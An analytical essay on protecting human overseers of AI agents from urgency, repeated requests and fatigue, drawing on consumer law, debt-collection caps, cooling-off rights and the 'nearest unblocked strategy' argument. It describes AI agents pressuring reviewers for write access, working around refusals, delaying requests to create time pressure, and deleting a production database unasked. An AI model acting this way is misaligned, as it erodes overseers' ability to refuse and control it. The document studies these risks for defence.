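# High-pressure tactics, persistence and cooling-off rules as protection for the people who oversee AI systems

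## Urgency, repeated requests and the people who oversee AI systems

High-pressure tactics get a person to agree by limiting their time to decide, repeating the request or taking advantage of their tiredness. They are familiar from door-to-door and telephone sales, and consumer law responds with bans on some tactics, rights to cancel and compulsory waiting periods. Similar pressure can reach the people who oversee AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line or a database. Many agents stop along the way to ask a person for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk systems and override them. This power protects others only if the person overseeing the system is still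 able to refuse a request.

In an invented case, an AI agent is repairing a fault in a company's billing software. It can read the production database, which holds the customers' live records, but cannot change it. One afternoon the agent asks the reviewer on duty for write access, noting that the month's invoices go out at six. The reviewer refuses. Twenty minutes later the agent asks for write access again, this time describing it as a temporary permission to correct the 340 affected records so that the invoices can go out on time.

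The reviewer is an overseer, meaning a person who can approve, refuse or stop what an AI system does. The six o'clock deadline creates urgency, which is pressure to decide now, whether or not the deadline is real. The second message is an example of persistence, which means asking again after a refusal, in the same words or different ones. Attrition is the weakening of resistance or attention as requests accumulate. It occurs if more messages follow and the reviewer reads them less closely or gives in to make them stop. Attrition can also happen without persistence, because forty unrelated requests, each made once, can tire a reviewer.

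The agent in this case neither threatens nor lies. It announces no penalty for refusing, and it is correct that the invoices go out at six and that 340 records are wrong. Each message, taken alone, is true, polite and harmless, so a filter that checked for lies and threats one message at a time would let both through. Often that would be the right result. If the reviewer refused because access to the whole database was too much, for example, a narrower request is what the reviewer would want to see next. Pressure and a sensible response to criticism can look the same from outside, which makes a rule against pressure harder to write than a rule against fraud.

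Pressure can also arise without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users approve prompt after prompt so that the agent can carry on, until they stop paying close attention to what they approve. These users want the task finished, but they are also supposed to guard against its going wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that incentives could create a feedback loop. If developers count approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the system can come to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those.

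### What overseers do in practice

Software developers already oversee AI agents daily. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and sorted their oversight into four kinds of work. Developers set limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it may never delete, draft plans with the agent, watch it while it runs, and review the result. They talked most about reviewing results. They rarely watched an agent at work, and the researchers suspect this is because the developers assigned small tasks that finished quickly.

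Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. All the findings are self-reported. Of the 107, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, 52% checked the result at the end, and about half set limits in advance. A fifth approved requests by default. The high figure for interrupting is compatible with the earlier interviews, despite the apparent conflict, because this kind of survey question records whether people do something, not how often.

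What the agent is asking for matters a good deal when the overseer is under pressure. Approving a single action allows one change, such as correcting one customer's record. Approving a plan commits the overseer to a series of steps known only in outline, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers tend to treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then does. Granting access goes further, because it covers every later change it permits. One developer in the study by Salerno and colleagues opened a whole workspace to an agent that was supposed to change one project, and the agent changed others as well.

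What happens when an overseer does nothing is called the default. If an agent needs approval to change a database, the database stays as it was until the overseer responds, but an agent that is already running continues until someone stops it. A worn-out reviewer who no longer answers messages is therefore dangerous only in the second case. Similarly, a compulsory wait before granting write access might protect the customers' records, but a wait before an emergency stop would put them at risk.

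Much of the urgency in these accounts came from the developers' own work, not from the agent. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver, there would be no reading, only generating, testing and shipping. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. An agent that mentions the six o'clock deadline to such a person adds to existing pressure, and a rule that stopped the agent from mentioning it would not remove the deadline.

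### Why one yes can outweigh many refusals

After a refusal, the agent can ask again within an hour or even a minute, and the reviewer can still say yes. Approval may have permanent effects, since revoking the access later does not restore what the agent has overwritten in the meantime.

Repeating a request can raise an agent's chance of getting a yes even if the reviewer is as careful at the twentieth request as at the first. If each request independently has the same small chance *p* of approval, the chance of at least one yes in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that chance is about 40% after ten requests and about 64% after twenty. If repetition wears the reviewer down, *p* rises and the chance of at least one yes climbs faster. If repetition makes the reviewer suspicious, or the reviewer remembers the last answer and sticks to it, *p* falls and the agent gains much less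 from persisting.

*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent working on a routine task deleted the production database and then the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent did this on its own initiative to fix a credential mismatch, without asking for confirmation. No reviewer was involved, so none was pressured, but the case shows how much damage an agent with write access can do. It also shows that people can call a loss irreversible before they know whether it is. Crane first announced that three months of reservations were gone, then confirmed two days after the incident that the company had recovered the data.

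The developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed already consider whether an action can be undone. One was wary of any request to delete, preferred to do justified deletions by hand, and relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. The researchers suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation if it can't.

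Refusals can also do harm. If the deadline is real, the invoices go out wrong or late, and a missed deadline is sometimes as irreversible as a deleted table. If an agent could never ask twice, every hasty refusal would be permanent. The case for protecting overseers therefore depends on how much harm a mistaken approval can do, and it is weaker where a mistaken refusal does comparable harm.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

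A rule against asking again after a refusal is the obvious response to the second message in the billing case, but an old argument gives reason to doubt that it would hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, made the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on the field. The entry describes how a goal-seeking system responds when people forbid one way of reaching its goal.

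A system searches for the action that best serves its objective, U₁, and finds X₁. People see that X₁ is bad and add a penalty, P₁, that covers it. Under the new objective, U₂, which combines U₁ and P₁, the system chooses something acceptable for a while. Then it gains computing power or a better understanding of the world, which gives it more options. The best action under U₂ is now X₂, which closely resembles X₁ but differs just enough to escape the penalty. This happens because P₁ covers only X₁, while U₂ still includes whatever made X₁ attractive.

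Yudkowsky describes a system whose goal is to make people happy. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving them heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so the system turns to cocaine. When they penalise a list of drugs, it plans to research one that isn't on the list. After further patches, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do so, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily, because persuasion is the nearest route still open.

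Arbital lists three conditions under which the pattern should recur. First, the system must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search that can land on a close neighbour of the blocked action. Second, the domain must be too rich for people to list all the neighbours. In noughts and crosses, people can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is equivalent, but in the real world there is nearly always another chemical or trick that would work. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value, such as checkmate in chess. Human firms do something similar when a law bans a profitable practice and they switch to the closest one that obeys the letter of the law. Yudkowsky concludes that it is safer to list the strategies a system may use than to allow everything except a list of forbidden ones.

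Ordinary language gives an AI agent many ways around a rule. An agent forbidden to cite deadlines can still report, without comment, that the invoice run is scheduled for six. If it may not request write access a second time, it can ask for permission to run a script that makes the same changes, or put the question to the reviewer who comes on shift at five. A reviewer's refusal can be worked around in the same way as a written rule. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* applies this reasoning to the users themselves. If a system's goal depends on its users, it has by default an incentive to influence them, and a system that takes instructions will predict more success if those instructions are easier to carry out. The entry concerns artificial general intelligence, and the incentive it describes is a theoretical prediction.

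Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the Arbital entry that no sensible designer would build a system to maximise one thing and then rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. Christiano thought the problem counted against that design and might not arise in others. Yudkowsky thought the disagreement depended on whether advanced systems will choose actions by their consequences, or maximise anything over a rich space of options, and expected that they would. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers the hope that a system could learn the general point of a restriction from enough examples, but leaves the question open because the system might learn to manipulate the human who supplies them. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers a system that wants both to achieve an outcome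 and to respect social norms, and raises the concern that it would still reach the outcome by a more gradual route.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had experienced something similar at work. The developer was debugging with OpenAI's agent Codex, in a mode that should have asked for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the developer felt that it had worked around the refusals. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers interpret it cautiously. Agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, and the other way may be acceptable, but the developer could not tell whether it was. The researchers propose that tools should let people distinguish a refusal of one action, such as reading the passwords file, from a refusal of everything that would need the password. In the billing case,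 the reviewer's first refusal could have meant either.

### Four remedies and what divides them

A prohibition forbids a pressure tactic, such as citing a deadline or asking again after a refusal. A cooling-off right lets the person who agreed cancel within a set time, and the agreement stands unless they do. A deferral imposes a wait before the overseer can decide or before the decision takes effect. The remaining remedy is to ask less often, either by limiting how often someone may ask (a contact cap) or by settling low-risk requests without a person.

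Prohibition, cancellation and deferral each assume something different about how pressure works. A prohibition needs a definition of the tactic that a capable system cannot evade, and it does nothing about deadlines set by the overseer's own employer. Cancellation helps only if someone can still undo the action and if people who gave in to pressure do go back and reverse their decisions. Deferral assumes that pressure fades during the wait. That is plausible for a reviewer flustered by a deadline, but much less so if the agent may keep sending messages, because the wait then gives it more time to wear the reviewer down.

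Asking less often makes sense if the damage comes from the number of requests, but a single urgent message at the right moment would still get through. It also shifts the difficulty to whoever decides which requests need a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how people click yes by reflex when there are too many approval prompts, while irreversible damage gets through if there are too few. It proposes sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much harm they could do, so that the person sees only those that automatic rules have neither blocked nor allowed. If the sorting goes wrong, the request for write access may never reach the reviewer.

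## The case for banning pressure tactics

A ban requires no action from the person under pressure. A reviewer with a right to cancel still has to notice the mistake and act in time, but under a ban on asking again, the reviewer should never receive a second request for write access. A ban also applies before the reviewer approves anything, which matters most when nobody can undo the result.

Remedies other than a ban demand effort from the people they protect. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes this its main complaint, arguing that EU consumer law leaves customers too much of the work of defending themselves against traps that companies design. Cookie banners, for example, began as a sound legal protection, but companies made them hard to get through, and the resulting frustration became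 an argument against privacy law itself. A safeguard that asked overseers one more question could backfire in the same way, because too many questions already cause approval fatigue.

Domínguez de Olazábal also treats vulnerability as dependent on the situation. Exhaustion, money worries or distress can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. A remedy that relies on alertness therefore helps people least when they are tired, while a ban helps them equally throughout a shift.

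A ban on a named tactic also makes a breach easier to prove. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing EU law often prohibited deceptive design already, but notes that regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments and that the practices spread anyway. If the law names the tactic, the regulator only has to show that the company used it. Similarly, an AI developer can test before release how often an agent asks again after a refusal, but it is much harder to test whether the agent meets a standard such as "treat overseers fairly".

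### What European law forbids

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to show that a particular customer gave in. A trader may not falsely claim that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. A salesperson may not ignore a request to leave someone's home or not to return, and a trader may not make persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media. The last two rules have an exception for enforcing a contractual obligation, as far as national law justifies it.

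A practice that is not on the directive's blacklist is still aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Courts consider timing and persistence, among other factors, when they judge this. A true deadline is not on the blacklist, but exploiting one can still count as aggressive.

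The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to the second message in the billing case. Its Article 25 forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The article allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on how this ban applies to certain practices, including asking users again for a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups that interfere with their use of the service. Repeated asking may therefore fall under the ban, but a regulator still has to show that it deceives or manipulates. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers.

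On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a wider law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and it would carry over the existing blacklist and the rules on aggressive practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on it, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

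Article 10 of the proposal would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also add ten deceptive design practices to the blacklist, in a new part. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the ten include repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, mentions false claims that stock is running low, which would join the older entry on false time limits. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

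Artificial intelligence is a smaller part of the proposal. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it includes rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, and Article 17 lists certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive use. Companies would mostly have to let users turn such features off. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

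All these rules govern how businesses treat consumers or users of online platforms. The reviewer in the billing case is an employee deciding on the employer's behalf, and the agent is the employer's own tool, so consumer law would not forbid the second request even if the proposal passed unchanged. The proposal's value for workplace oversight is as a model that an employer or developer could copy.

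### Regulation F and the counting of calls

Debt collectors have an obvious reason to call again after a refusal, and US law limits how often they can. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids them to telephone someone repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse or harass, which leaves room to argue about how many calls are too many. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, set numbers in Regulation F. According to the summary that the CFPB (2020) published with the final rule, a collector presumptively breaks the law by calling a person more than seven times within seven days, or by calling within seven days after a telephone conversation with that person.

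The CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* applies both limits to each debt separately. The day of the conversation counts as the first of the seven days, so a collector who speaks to a debtor on Friday 14 August may call again on Friday 21 August. The gap works as a no-contact period, when the one asking may not approach the person deciding, but it covers only telephone calls.

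Both limits are presumptions that evidence can overturn. Seven calls in a week may still be harassment if the collector makes six of them in one day, calls twice within five minutes, or keeps calling someone who has already refused to pay. An eighth call may be lawful if a court ordered it or the debtor asked for information.

A debtor can also exempt a call from the limit by asking for it, for example by telling the collector to call back on Monday. In the billing case, a reviewer could likewise invite a narrower proposal, and the agent's next request would not count toward the cap, but without an invitation the agent would have to wait.

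A limit on the number of calls is easier to enforce than a rule about tone, because a collector, a debtor and a court can all read the same call log and reach the same number. To decide whether a call was meant to harass, they would have to work out what the caller intended and how the words came across. The CFPB reduces this difficulty by assuming, when someone challenges a presumption, that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions.

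The advantage of limiting the number of requests, rather than their tone, could be larger for AI agents. Permission requests often pass through software that displays them to the overseer. That software could count the requests and hold back any above the limit before the overseer saw them, without interpreting their wording. Judging tone would require a person or another model to decide whether "so that the invoices can go out on time" is useful information or pressure. An agent that is good with words might persuade that judge too, but it could not change the count by rewording its requests.

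Much of the CFPB's commentary is about what to count. It includes calls that ring unanswered but excludes those that meet a busy signal. More importantly, the limit applies to each debt separately, so if someone owes a medical debt and two credit card debts, a collector can place 21 unanswered calls in a week, assign seven to each debt and keep the presumption of compliance. The CFPB prevents this for student loans by treating all loans serviced under one account number as a single debt.

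The formula for repeated requests shows that a cap's effect depends on which requests are counted together. If an overseer has an independent 5% chance of approving each request, a cap of seven limits the chance of at least one approval to about 30%. If the agent can present the same goal as three separate matters, with seven requests for each, the chance rises to about 66%. In the billing case, a request for write access and a request to run a script that makes the same changes should therefore share one allowance. Someone has to decide that they belong together, which brings back some of the judgement that counting was supposed to avoid. Counting everything an agent asks of anyone during a task would avoid most of that judgement, but harmless questions would then use up the allowance.

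### What AI developers tell their models

AI developers have also written their own rules, which can apply at work as well as in shops. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbade Claude to manipulate users against their interests through tactics such as false urgency, threats or exploiting their emotions. Businesses that build products on Claude could not switch this protection off. The constitution also told Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rough test, it said that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

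OpenAI took a somewhat different line in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It told models never to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, and it counted psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as steering. This wording fits the billing agent only loosely. The agent requests write access to finish a job the company gave it, so it could press the reviewer hard without any agenda of its own.

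Neither company set a numerical limit on how often a model may ask again after a refusal. Anthropic's wording clearly rules out an invented deadline but permits an accurate and relevant mention of a real one. A polite second request breaks no explicit rule in either document. Unlike a law or a software limit, these documents are used by developers to shape how a model behaves, and the model then has to recognise manipulation in its own messages. If training has gone wrong, the model's judgement of what counts as manipulation may be wrong too.

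### Where bans on pressure leak

A ban on named tactics leaves similar tactics available. Regulation F's limit of seven calls a week, for example, does not count text messages or emails, so a debt collector who has reached the limit can switch to those. Human collectors need time and staff to exploit such gaps, but an AI agent can draft twenty versions of a request in a minute, so it can quickly find the nearest unblocked strategy.

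Legislators can forbid manipulation in general, but then someone has to decide what counts as manipulation. The digital industry prefers this kind of law. *Digital fairness* (2025), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that EU consumer law rests on principles so that it can adapt to new practices, including false urgency, without constant revision. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law addresses the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*. A principle does cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet. But deceptive design spread for years under the 2005 directive, which counts against relying on principles alone. A company that expects a long argument over whether it broke the law has little reason to stop in the meantime.

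The wording of a general rule can also exclude the people who most need it. Under Article 5 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer can count as vulnerable because of a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, as well as categories such as age or disability. But a reviewer handling the fortieth request of an ordinary afternoon would probably not meet that standard, even though attrition relies on ordinary tiredness.

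Honest warnings are even harder to separate from pressure. "The invoices go out at six" could be the most useful sentence in the agent's message, the one that makes the reviewer stop thinking, or both. A ban on mentioning deadlines would keep overseers from learning things they need to know, so some would wrongly refuse or delay urgent repairs. If the ban covered only false deadlines, agents could still use true ones to pressure reviewers.

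The CFPB's commentary has a usable test for this problem. Suppose a collector and a debtor spoke on Friday, so another call within the week would presumptively break the rule. On Monday the collector learns that the debtor's payment has failed and that the creditor will charge a late fee after Tuesday. A call to warn the debtor may be excusable, because it could avert a demonstrable harm, time is short, and the collector does not control the fee. Suppose the collector instead calls on Monday to offer a "one-time only" discount that supposedly ends the next day. If the collector could in fact offer it until the end of August, the excuse fails because the collector created the deadline.

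Under this test, the agent in the billing case could mention six o'clock, because the company set the time of the invoice run. The test would also expose a subtler tactic, which is delaying the request. Suppose the agent found the 340 faulty records at ten in the morning but didn't ask for write access until half past five. The deadline would be real and everything in the message would be true, but the agent would have created the shortage of time by waiting. A reviewer could detect this only with a record of when the agent first knew about the problem. Few people would think to look for this record with half an hour left, so the software would have to show it alongside the request.

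### Caps backed by a general rule

Defenders of prohibition can reply that a ban can combine precise limits with a broad rule, as Regulation F does. Besides limiting calls, it forbids any conduct, through any medium, whose natural consequence is to harass, oppress or abuse. In one CFPB example, a collector never telephones but sends numerous unsolicited texts a day for several days, which breaks no specific limit but probably violates the general rule. In another, a collector makes exactly seven calls and also sends several emails. The calls comply with the cap and the emails alone would be acceptable, but together they probably amount to harassment. A debtor can also tell a collector to stop using a particular medium, and with few exceptions the collector must obey.

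The European proposal has a similar structure. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) had asked for blacklist entries and a general ban on deceptive design, and the Commission proposed both. The act would also let the Commission extend the new part of the blacklist without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, because unfair practices also occur offline. They also list Article 29, an anti-circumvention rule that would forbid any conduct that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. Regulators would not have to name each substitute tactic first, because the rule covers substitutes in general.

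These provisions narrow the gap, but they work slowly. A regulator who relies on a general clause has to collect evidence and argue the case, usually after the harm is done, and the Commission can add a tactic to a blacklist only once it knows of it. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, expect the act to bring benefits if authorities enforce it consistently. BEUC also asked legislators to adjust the burden of proof in consumers' favour. That change would also suit AI agents, because the company that runs an agent usually holds the logs and can show what information the agent had, and when, more easily than a tired reviewer can.

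At the billing company, the combination might start with software that allowed one request for each change to the production database and held back further requests until a reviewer invited them or new facts came to light. The limit would apply to the task, whoever was reviewing it, so the agent could not start again with the reviewer who comes on shift at five. Someone not on duty would later read the whole exchange and look for pressure tactics that the limit had not prevented, such as delaying a request until late in the day. Deciding whether the facts had really changed would still take judgement, and an agent that wanted to ask again would have a reason to find new facts.

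This design is inferred from debt collection. Regulation F sets out what collectors may do but includes no data on whether people give in less often under the cap. Even if the design worked as intended, it would allow a truthful, prompt first request. A reviewer who is behind on other work could approve that request in seconds without the agent breaking any rule, and the company would then need a way to reverse the approval.

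## The case for a right to cancel afterwards

A cooling-off right helps people after they have agreed to something, when a ban on pressure no longer does. The reviewer who approved the write access, or a householder who signed for an encyclopedia, can still cancel even if nobody broke a rule. But the right directly helps only people who use it.

### From hire purchase to the doorstep

*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the idea to Britain's Molony Report of 1962, the final report of a committee on consumer protection. The committee was concerned about hire purchase, in which customers take goods home, pay in instalments and own them only after the last payment. It wanted everyone to have a full opportunity to understand the bargain and weigh it against their needs and means before taking on such a debt.

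The committee had doubts about its own remedy. It called it "novel and not inherently attractive" to suggest that adults should not be free to strike a bargain on the spot, or that one side could cancel it afterwards. It also expected evasion, because a salesman willing to deceive a customer might also deceive the finance house (the company providing the credit) about the order of events. An AI agent that records when a reviewer approved its request could likewise misreport the time, so separate software should keep that record.

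Parliament adopted a cooling-off right in the Hire-Purchase Act 1964. Michigan passed its own law in 1965, and by 1971 a witness counted 21 US states and three cities with similar laws. Congress considered a law on door-to-door sales but never enacted it, though it did give borrowers three business days to withdraw from many loans secured on their homes in the Truth in Lending Act of 1968.

That provision began as a proposal by Representative Cahill to make lenders disclose the terms of a loan three days before the borrower committed to it. The House of Representatives agreed without debate. Negotiators from the House and Senate then replaced the advance notice with a right to cancel afterwards, and gave no reason in their report. The change put the burden on the borrower, who now had to undo a loan instead of declining it.

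The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces much of federal consumer law, held hearings on door-to-door selling in 1971. It published its cooling-off rule in October 1972, and the rule took effect in 1974.

### What witnesses told the FTC

The hearings produced many accounts of salesmen whom people could not get rid of. Dianne McKaig of the Michigan Consumer Council said that high-pressure salesmen exploited good manners by staying until they wore down householders who were too embarrassed to ask them to leave. Joseph Preloznik, the director of Judicare, described people too timid to send a salesman away, who signed contracts they had hardly read so that he would go. Richard Levin, a law student, pointed out that a shopper can get away from a salesman by walking out of the store, but a householder who walks out leaves the salesman inside the home.

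Christian White of the Public Interest Research Group had himself dealt with a magazine salesman who came to his door in Philadelphia and said that each subscription earned the salesman points towards a college scholarship. White refused twice, and each time the salesman restarted the pitch. The salesman also told White that he could cancel the contract at any time. White finally agreed because he saw no other way to get the salesman out.

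Once alone, White read the contract without distraction and found that it differed from what the salesman had described. White immediately tried to cancel, but failed. When White threatened to stop the cheque, the company threatened to damage White's credit rating. The company's office address also turned out to be false. White ended up with a long, expensive subscription to unwanted magazines.

This is one witness's story from a hearing about a proposed rule, but it fits the theory behind cooling-off rights well. The salesman's persistence worked while he was in the room, and White's judgement recovered soon after he left. The story also shows how a seller can use the promise of cancellation to get agreement. In the billing case, the agent could do the same by truthfully reminding the reviewer that write access can be revoked at any time.

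Other witnesses described pressure to decide quickly. According to Richard Givens, a customer could feel that they should settle the matter at once because the salesman had taken the trouble to come. The salesman could add to this pressure by explaining that he could not offer the discount if he had to come back.

Some sales scripts relied on confusion as well as pressure. At a Senate hearing in 1968, Maryland's attorney general, Francis Burch, submitted a script for selling a camera and accessories. The salesman first gave the price as $9.97 a year. He later asked customers to pay $9.97 a month instead, which would settle everything in 15 months and save the company about 14 years of bookkeeping. The total was about $150 either way, but customers could work that out more easily once the salesman had left.

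It is harder to establish how common such selling was. Door-to-door sales accounted for 68 of 800 complaints to McKaig's council in a year, and for 670 of 3,000 to Wisconsin's attorney general. McKaig acknowledged that the Michigan figures were not a reliable sample. By contrast, Allen Bachman of the National Better Business Bureau told the Senate that the bureau's files held only 35 complaints against 30 door-to-door companies over five years. But he also reported that Better Business Bureaus received 23,298 complaints about home improvement in 1967, and agreed that these came largely from direct sales. Sovern considers the supporters' case plausible but "not airtight".

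### How cancellation is supposed to defeat pressure

Representative Fred Rooney, a supporter, told the FTC that a right to cancel would let consumers revoke decisions they had made in haste, often because of pressure, cajoling or intimidation. This assumes that people recover their judgement once the seller has left. A 1968 empirical study of direct selling by the *UCLA Law Review* gave this assumption some support. It reported that some customers realised only after the salesman had gone that they did not want or need what they had bought.

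Senator Frank Moss described the right to cancel as a deterrent. If a purchase has to make as much sense after reflection as during the pitch, a seller gains nothing by rushing the customer into signing. This would protect even people who never cancel, because sellers would have less reason to pressure anyone.

The deterrent is stronger when more of the pressured buyers cancel. Suppose a salesman makes 10 sales per 100 visits with a calm pitch and 15 with an aggressive one. He gains nothing from the aggression if all five extra buyers cancel, but he keeps four extra sales if only one does. Richard Goodman of the direct seller C.H. Stuart objected at the hearings that the companies causing the problems could live with an occasional cancellation.

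Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh restated the case in economic terms in a 2000 article, which Sovern quotes. They justified cooling-off periods by three problems:

- **Irrational behaviour.** Aggressive selling distorts what buyers want and how they perceive risk. The right works if their perception returns to normal before the period ends.
- **Situational monopoly.** A salesman in someone's living room has no competitors there, so the buyer cannot easily compare prices until he leaves.
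- **Unequal information.** The seller knows more about the quality of the goods than the buyer, who may find out more during the period and cancel if they are poor.

Rekaiti and Van den Bergh added a caveat similar to Goodman's objection. If most customers accept whatever they get, a trader may profit more by continuing to sell low quality and refunding the few who cancel.

All three problems have counterparts in the billing case. The deadline may fluster the reviewer, the reviewer may have no plan to consider but the agent's, and the agent has examined the database more closely than the reviewer. With time to reconsider, the reviewer could calm down, ask a colleague for another way to repair the records and check the agent's account against the logs.

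Deterrence carries over less well to AI agents. A seller loses money when a buyer cancels. Under the Truth in Lending Act, for example, cancellation voids the lender's claim on the home, and each side must return what it has received. Suppose, though, that the reviewer approves the second request and the agent corrects all 340 records before six. If the reviewer revokes the access that evening, the agent has already finished its task and loses nothing. To give the agent something to lose, the company would have to restore the old records on cancellation and count the task as unfinished. Even then, the agent would have reason to hold back only if its training or instructions made it take that outcome into account.

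### A right that needs no proof of pressure

Someone who cancels does not have to show wrongdoing. Consumers in the EU, for example, can withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, according to the legal news site Mondaq. A right to cancel therefore avoids the hardest problem with bans, which is telling pressure from useful information. A reviewer can withdraw approval without having to make that distinction, accuse the agent of manipulation or admit to having been manipulated.

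A right to cancel would also let reviewers reverse a rushed decision, whether the pressure came from the agent, a manager or a long shift.

A right to cancel also makes enforcement simpler. Under the FTC's summary of its rule, it is unfair and deceptive for a seller not to tell the buyer about this right. An inspector can check the paperwork for the notice without reconstructing the sales pitch. The equivalent check on an AI agent would be whether it gave the reviewer instructions for cancelling and a deadline.

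If the company did not ask for reasons, though, it could not tell from cancellations alone whether an agent had pressured its reviewers, proposed a bad repair or simply asked before someone found a better option. An optional question about the reason would help, provided the cancellation took effect whether or not the reviewer answered.

### The rules now in force

The FTC's rule covers sales in buyers' homes and at other places away from the seller's normal place of business, such as hotels. Buyers have three business days to cancel for a full refund. The minimum purchase is $25 in the home and $130 at temporary locations. Sellers must give buyers a summary of the right to cancel and two copies of a cancellation form. The FTC exempts sellers of arts and crafts at fairs, and vehicle dealers who sell at temporary sites if they have a permanent place of business.

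The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made online or away from a trader's premises. Member states may extend this to 30 days when a trader visits someone's home uninvited.

A long cooling-off period is of little use if people cannot find out how to cancel. Mondaq reports that EU legislators found complex procedures, hard-to-find forms and processes designed to deter people. In response, they required a withdrawal function. ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) explains that since 19 June 2026, the website or app through which someone buys must also make it easy to withdraw. By the same principle, a reviewer who can approve write access with one click should be able to revoke it without filing a support ticket.

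Alongside the Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission proposed a directive in November 2026 to simplify the Consumer Rights Directive. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) lists simpler information requirements for repeat purchases inside apps and clearer rules on cancelling digital media subscriptions within the withdrawal period. It lists no change to the length of that period, which is 14 days. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Digital Fairness Act would keep the existing exceptions for doorstep selling. Neither proposal is law yet, so the current right to withdraw remains in force.

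The Australian state of Victoria has tried several designs. One, described in Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), gave buyers ten days to cancel a purchase over $50 made in their home or workplace. They had six months if the seller didn't tell them about this right, and three months if the seller broke the rules on the timing and length of visits. An employer could likewise give reviewers longer to cancel an approval when an agent's request had left out an important fact.

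Victoria also let sellers of second-hand cars keep $100 or 1% of the price, whichever was greater, when a buyer cancelled within three business days. Such a fee discourages casual cancellations, but it also gives someone who was pressured into buying a reason to keep the car.

Consumer Affairs Victoria concluded that cooling-off periods help most when people sign soon after negotiations begin, and when they decide under pressure or in a passing emotional state. The agency also considered it important that people have second thoughts or get new information before the period ends. Buyers of retirement homes and building work rarely used their right to cancel, because long negotiations gave them time to withdraw before signing.

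The billing case meets the first two conditions, since only minutes pass between the second request and the decision, and a deadline is near. Whether it meets the third depends on the error. A reviewer might spot a wrongly corrected address the next morning, but a subtle mistake in the tax calculation could go unnoticed until customers complain weeks later, after a three-day right to cancel has expired.

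### Freedom and cost

The Molony committee's first doubt, that adults should be free to bind themselves at once, remains the main objection in principle. Supporters reply that buyers can still agree on the spot and lose only the ability to make the agreement final immediately. The economist Colin Camerer, quoted by Consumer Affairs Victoria, called such policies "conservative paternalism". He argued that they greatly help people who act on impulse and at most make everyone else wait three days unnecessarily.

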